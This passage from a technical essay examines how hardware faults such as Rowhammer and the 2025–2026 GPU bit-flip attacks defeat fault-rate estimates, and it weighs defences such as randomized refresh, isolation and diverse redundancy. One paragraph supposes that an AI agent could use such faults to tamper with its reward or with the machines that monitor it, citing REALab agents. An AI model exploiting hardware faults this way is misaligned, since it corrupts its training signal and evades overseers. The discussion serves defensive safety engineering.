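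Such errors can stay hidden for a very long time. Littlewood and Strigini cite data in which about a third of the faults in some large software systems each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. If a chip design contained an error that rare, engineers testing a few hundred samples would probably miss it, while a fleet of a million chips would encounter it about every two days.

The hardware model can also omit physical effects. *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* (Kim, Daly and colleagues, 2014) described the effect behind the Rowhammer attack. Ordinary computer memory stores each bit as an electric charge that slowly leaks away, so the chip recharges every row of cells at regular intervals. Opening a row to read it slightly disturbs the neighbouring rows. If a program makes the chip open the same row often enough between recharges, cells in the neighbouring rows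 can lose their bits.

In a Rowhammer attack, a program alters other memory cells just by reading data it has permission to read. This breaks the hardware model's rule that an instruction changes only the cells it writes to. A proof that programs can't alter each other's data may therefore not hold on the real machine, even if it is valid for the model.

The team's later summary, *RowHammer* (Kim, Daly and colleagues, 2016), reports errors in 110 of 129 memory modules from three major manufacturers. The oldest affected module dated from 2010, and every module from 2012 and 2013 was affected. An engineer with complete error records for pre-2010 modules would have had no reason to expect these errors. The manufacturers' tests missed them too. Finding all the vulnerable cells in a module could take days or weeks, and hardly any of them were the cells that leak charge fastest on their own.

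Researchers are still working out how to describe these effects and estimate their probability. *A Principled Architecture-Level Error Model* (2026) proposes a model of the errors, and *An Empirical Framework for Quantifying DRAM Read-Disturbance-Induced System Failure Probability (QRD)* (2026) addresses how likely those errors are to make a system fail. Researchers also keep finding new effects. *ColumnDisturb* (2025) describes a different kind of disturbance, which affects memory cells in the same column.

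### Rowhammer on graphics processors

For about a decade, Rowhammer research mostly studied the memory attached to ordinary processors. *GPUHammer* (2025) then reported eight bit flips in the memory of an NVIDIA workstation GPU, the RTX A6000. It found none on a laptop GPU or on the A100, a data-centre chip with a different type of memory called HBM. In July 2025, NVIDIA said that switching on error correction mitigates the problem, according to The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026).

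A year later, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) flipped bits on four workstation GPU models, including the A6000, in *GPUThor*. Some flips came in groups too large for the error-correcting code to repair, and on the A6000 the researchers gained full control of the host computer even with error correction switched on. NVIDIA issued another security notice on 21 August 2026, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*.

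With error correction off, bit flips on the A6000 rose from about 16 per gigabyte in the 2025 attack to more than 114,000 per gigabyte in the 2026 attack, a factor of about 7,000. The increase came from the attack method, so the earlier count was not a stable property of the hardware and could not be used in a fault bound.

The A100's clean result in 2025 is therefore only weak evidence that HBM is safe from Rowhammer. *ColumnDisturb* reports a different effect in all four HBM2 chips tested, but the experiments waited one to four seconds between recharges, far longer than memory normally does.

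### When someone picks the bit

An average fault rate doesn't apply to faults that someone causes on purpose. In the earlier language-model example, the hardware term of 10^-13 was the chance that a fault touches a query multiplied by the chance that the fault makes the query catastrophic. If someone can flip any bit at any time and knows which bit matters, both probabilities are close to 1, even though random flips almost never hit the few sensitive bits in a model.

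Rowhammer gives an attacker less control than that, because manufacturing variations determine which bits can be flipped. But the same cells tend to fail every time. In ten repetitions of the 2014 experiment, more than 70% of the cells that failed did so in all ten. *RowHammer: A Retrospective* describes the flips as occurring at "consistently predictable bit locations". An attacker can therefore look for a vulnerable cell first and exploit it when something valuable is stored there.

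How much of a measured rate remains useful depends on what the attacker can select:

| What someone can select | What the measured rate still shows |
|---|---|
| Nothing | How often faults happen, and how much harm they do if the tests used realistic faults |
| The program running when a random fault strikes | How often faults happen, but not how much harm they do |
| The inputs to a chip with a known defect | How many chips have such defects, but not how often this one errs |
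| The bit and the moment | Nothing about the attack |

Govindavajhala and Appel's Java program, which waited for a random memory error, belongs in the second row. Selection can also happen without an attacker. As in the coin example from the section on self-modifying agents, a correct average can mislead whenever the cases that reach the system aren't a random sample.

A capable AI system might discover such faults if it could run its own code and had something to gain, such as a higher reward. There is some evidence for this. Rowhammer needs no special permissions and gives repeatable results, and the simple agents in REALab learned to interfere with their reward once their actions could reach it. But trial and error seems a poor way to find Rowhammer. In the 2014 tests, no errors appeared when the openings of a row were more than 500 nanoseconds apart, so an attempt that was nearly fast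 enough would have given the same result as one that was far too slow. Specialists found the GPU attacks by looking for them, and had to work out undocumented details of the hardware. Accidental discovery during ordinary training therefore seems unlikely, but deliberate use by a language model that has read the published papers is harder to rule out.

### Limits, isolation and harmless failure

When an attacker chooses the faults, a safety argument can avoid relying on their probability by proving that the system stays safe as long as at most k faults occur, regardless of where and when. Fault-tolerant typed assembly language does this for one fault. Littlewood and Strigini suggest cautiously counting every case that exceeds such a limit as a system failure. Fleet data may give a reasonable estimate of how often random faults exceed the limit, but for chosen faults the frequency depends on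 how many an attacker can cause at once. Three bit flips can defeat the usual error-correcting code for memory, and Lin and colleagues produced three. Kim and colleagues had already found up to four in a small block of ordinary computer memory and warned that simple error correction can't prevent all Rowhammer errors.

Another defence uses random numbers that the attacker can't predict. Kim and colleagues proposed that whenever the memory closes a row, it should recharge one of the two neighbouring rows with probability 0.001. Each neighbour then has a 0.0005 chance of a recharge every time. If its cells can withstand 100,000 openings, the chance that an attacker gets that far before a recharge is

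*(1 − 0.0005)^100,000 ≈ 2 × 10^-22.*

At one attempt per 64 milliseconds, this comes to about 9 × 10^-14 errors a year, in line with the figure Kim and colleagues report for the worst possible access pattern. The defence slowed programs by only 0.2% on average. Unlike an average fault rate, the error bound holds even when an attacker chooses the accesses, but it still depends on the measured number of openings that cells can withstand. If the cells in a newer chip failed after 10,000 openings, the same setting would give each attempt nearly a 0.7% chance of success.

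Physical isolation reduces shared faults and opportunities to cause them. Butler and Finelli describe separate cases, separate power supplies, electrical isolation and shielding. To defend against Rowhammer on GPUs, GPUThor recommends not sharing a card between customers and restricting untrusted programs. OSG (2026), a consortium for shared research computing, tells its members to prioritize shared systems with the affected type of memory. The earlier advice to keep an agent's code off the machines that compute its rewards applies equally to the machines that hold its weights or monitor it.

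Diverse hardware helps only if the differences affect vulnerability to the fault in question. Rowhammer appeared in memory from all three manufacturers at about the same time, because all three were making cells smaller and packing them more closely. Buying from three suppliers in 2013 would have given no protection, but keeping one system with memory from 2009 might have. Diverse software has become cheaper to produce. *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with many AI-written versions of the same program. If one model writes them all, though, they may share mistakes even more often than the students' programs did.

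Some systems can stay safe without determining which copy is right. Knight and Leveson describe the Airbus A310, where two programs on different microprocessors controlled the slats and flaps on the wings. If their outputs differed by too much for a set time, the system disconnected, and backup procedures were enough to fly and land safely. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, a disagreement between two programs turned the signals red. In such designs, a shared fault is dangerous only if it makes both copies wrong in nearly the same way.

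Stopping the system when it detects a fault requires a harmless state to stop in, which an aircraft's flaps have but its flight controls as a whole do not. It also lets anyone who can cause a detectable fault stop the system at will. When error correction on the GPUs that Lin and colleagues attacked detects an error it can't repair, the card ends all running work and can't be used until someone resets it.

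More broadly, Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the surroundings so that no single computer needs an extremely low failure rate. Guidelines for the British nuclear industry at the time didn't let designers assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 emergencies. A designer who needed a lower figure had to add a separate safety mechanism.
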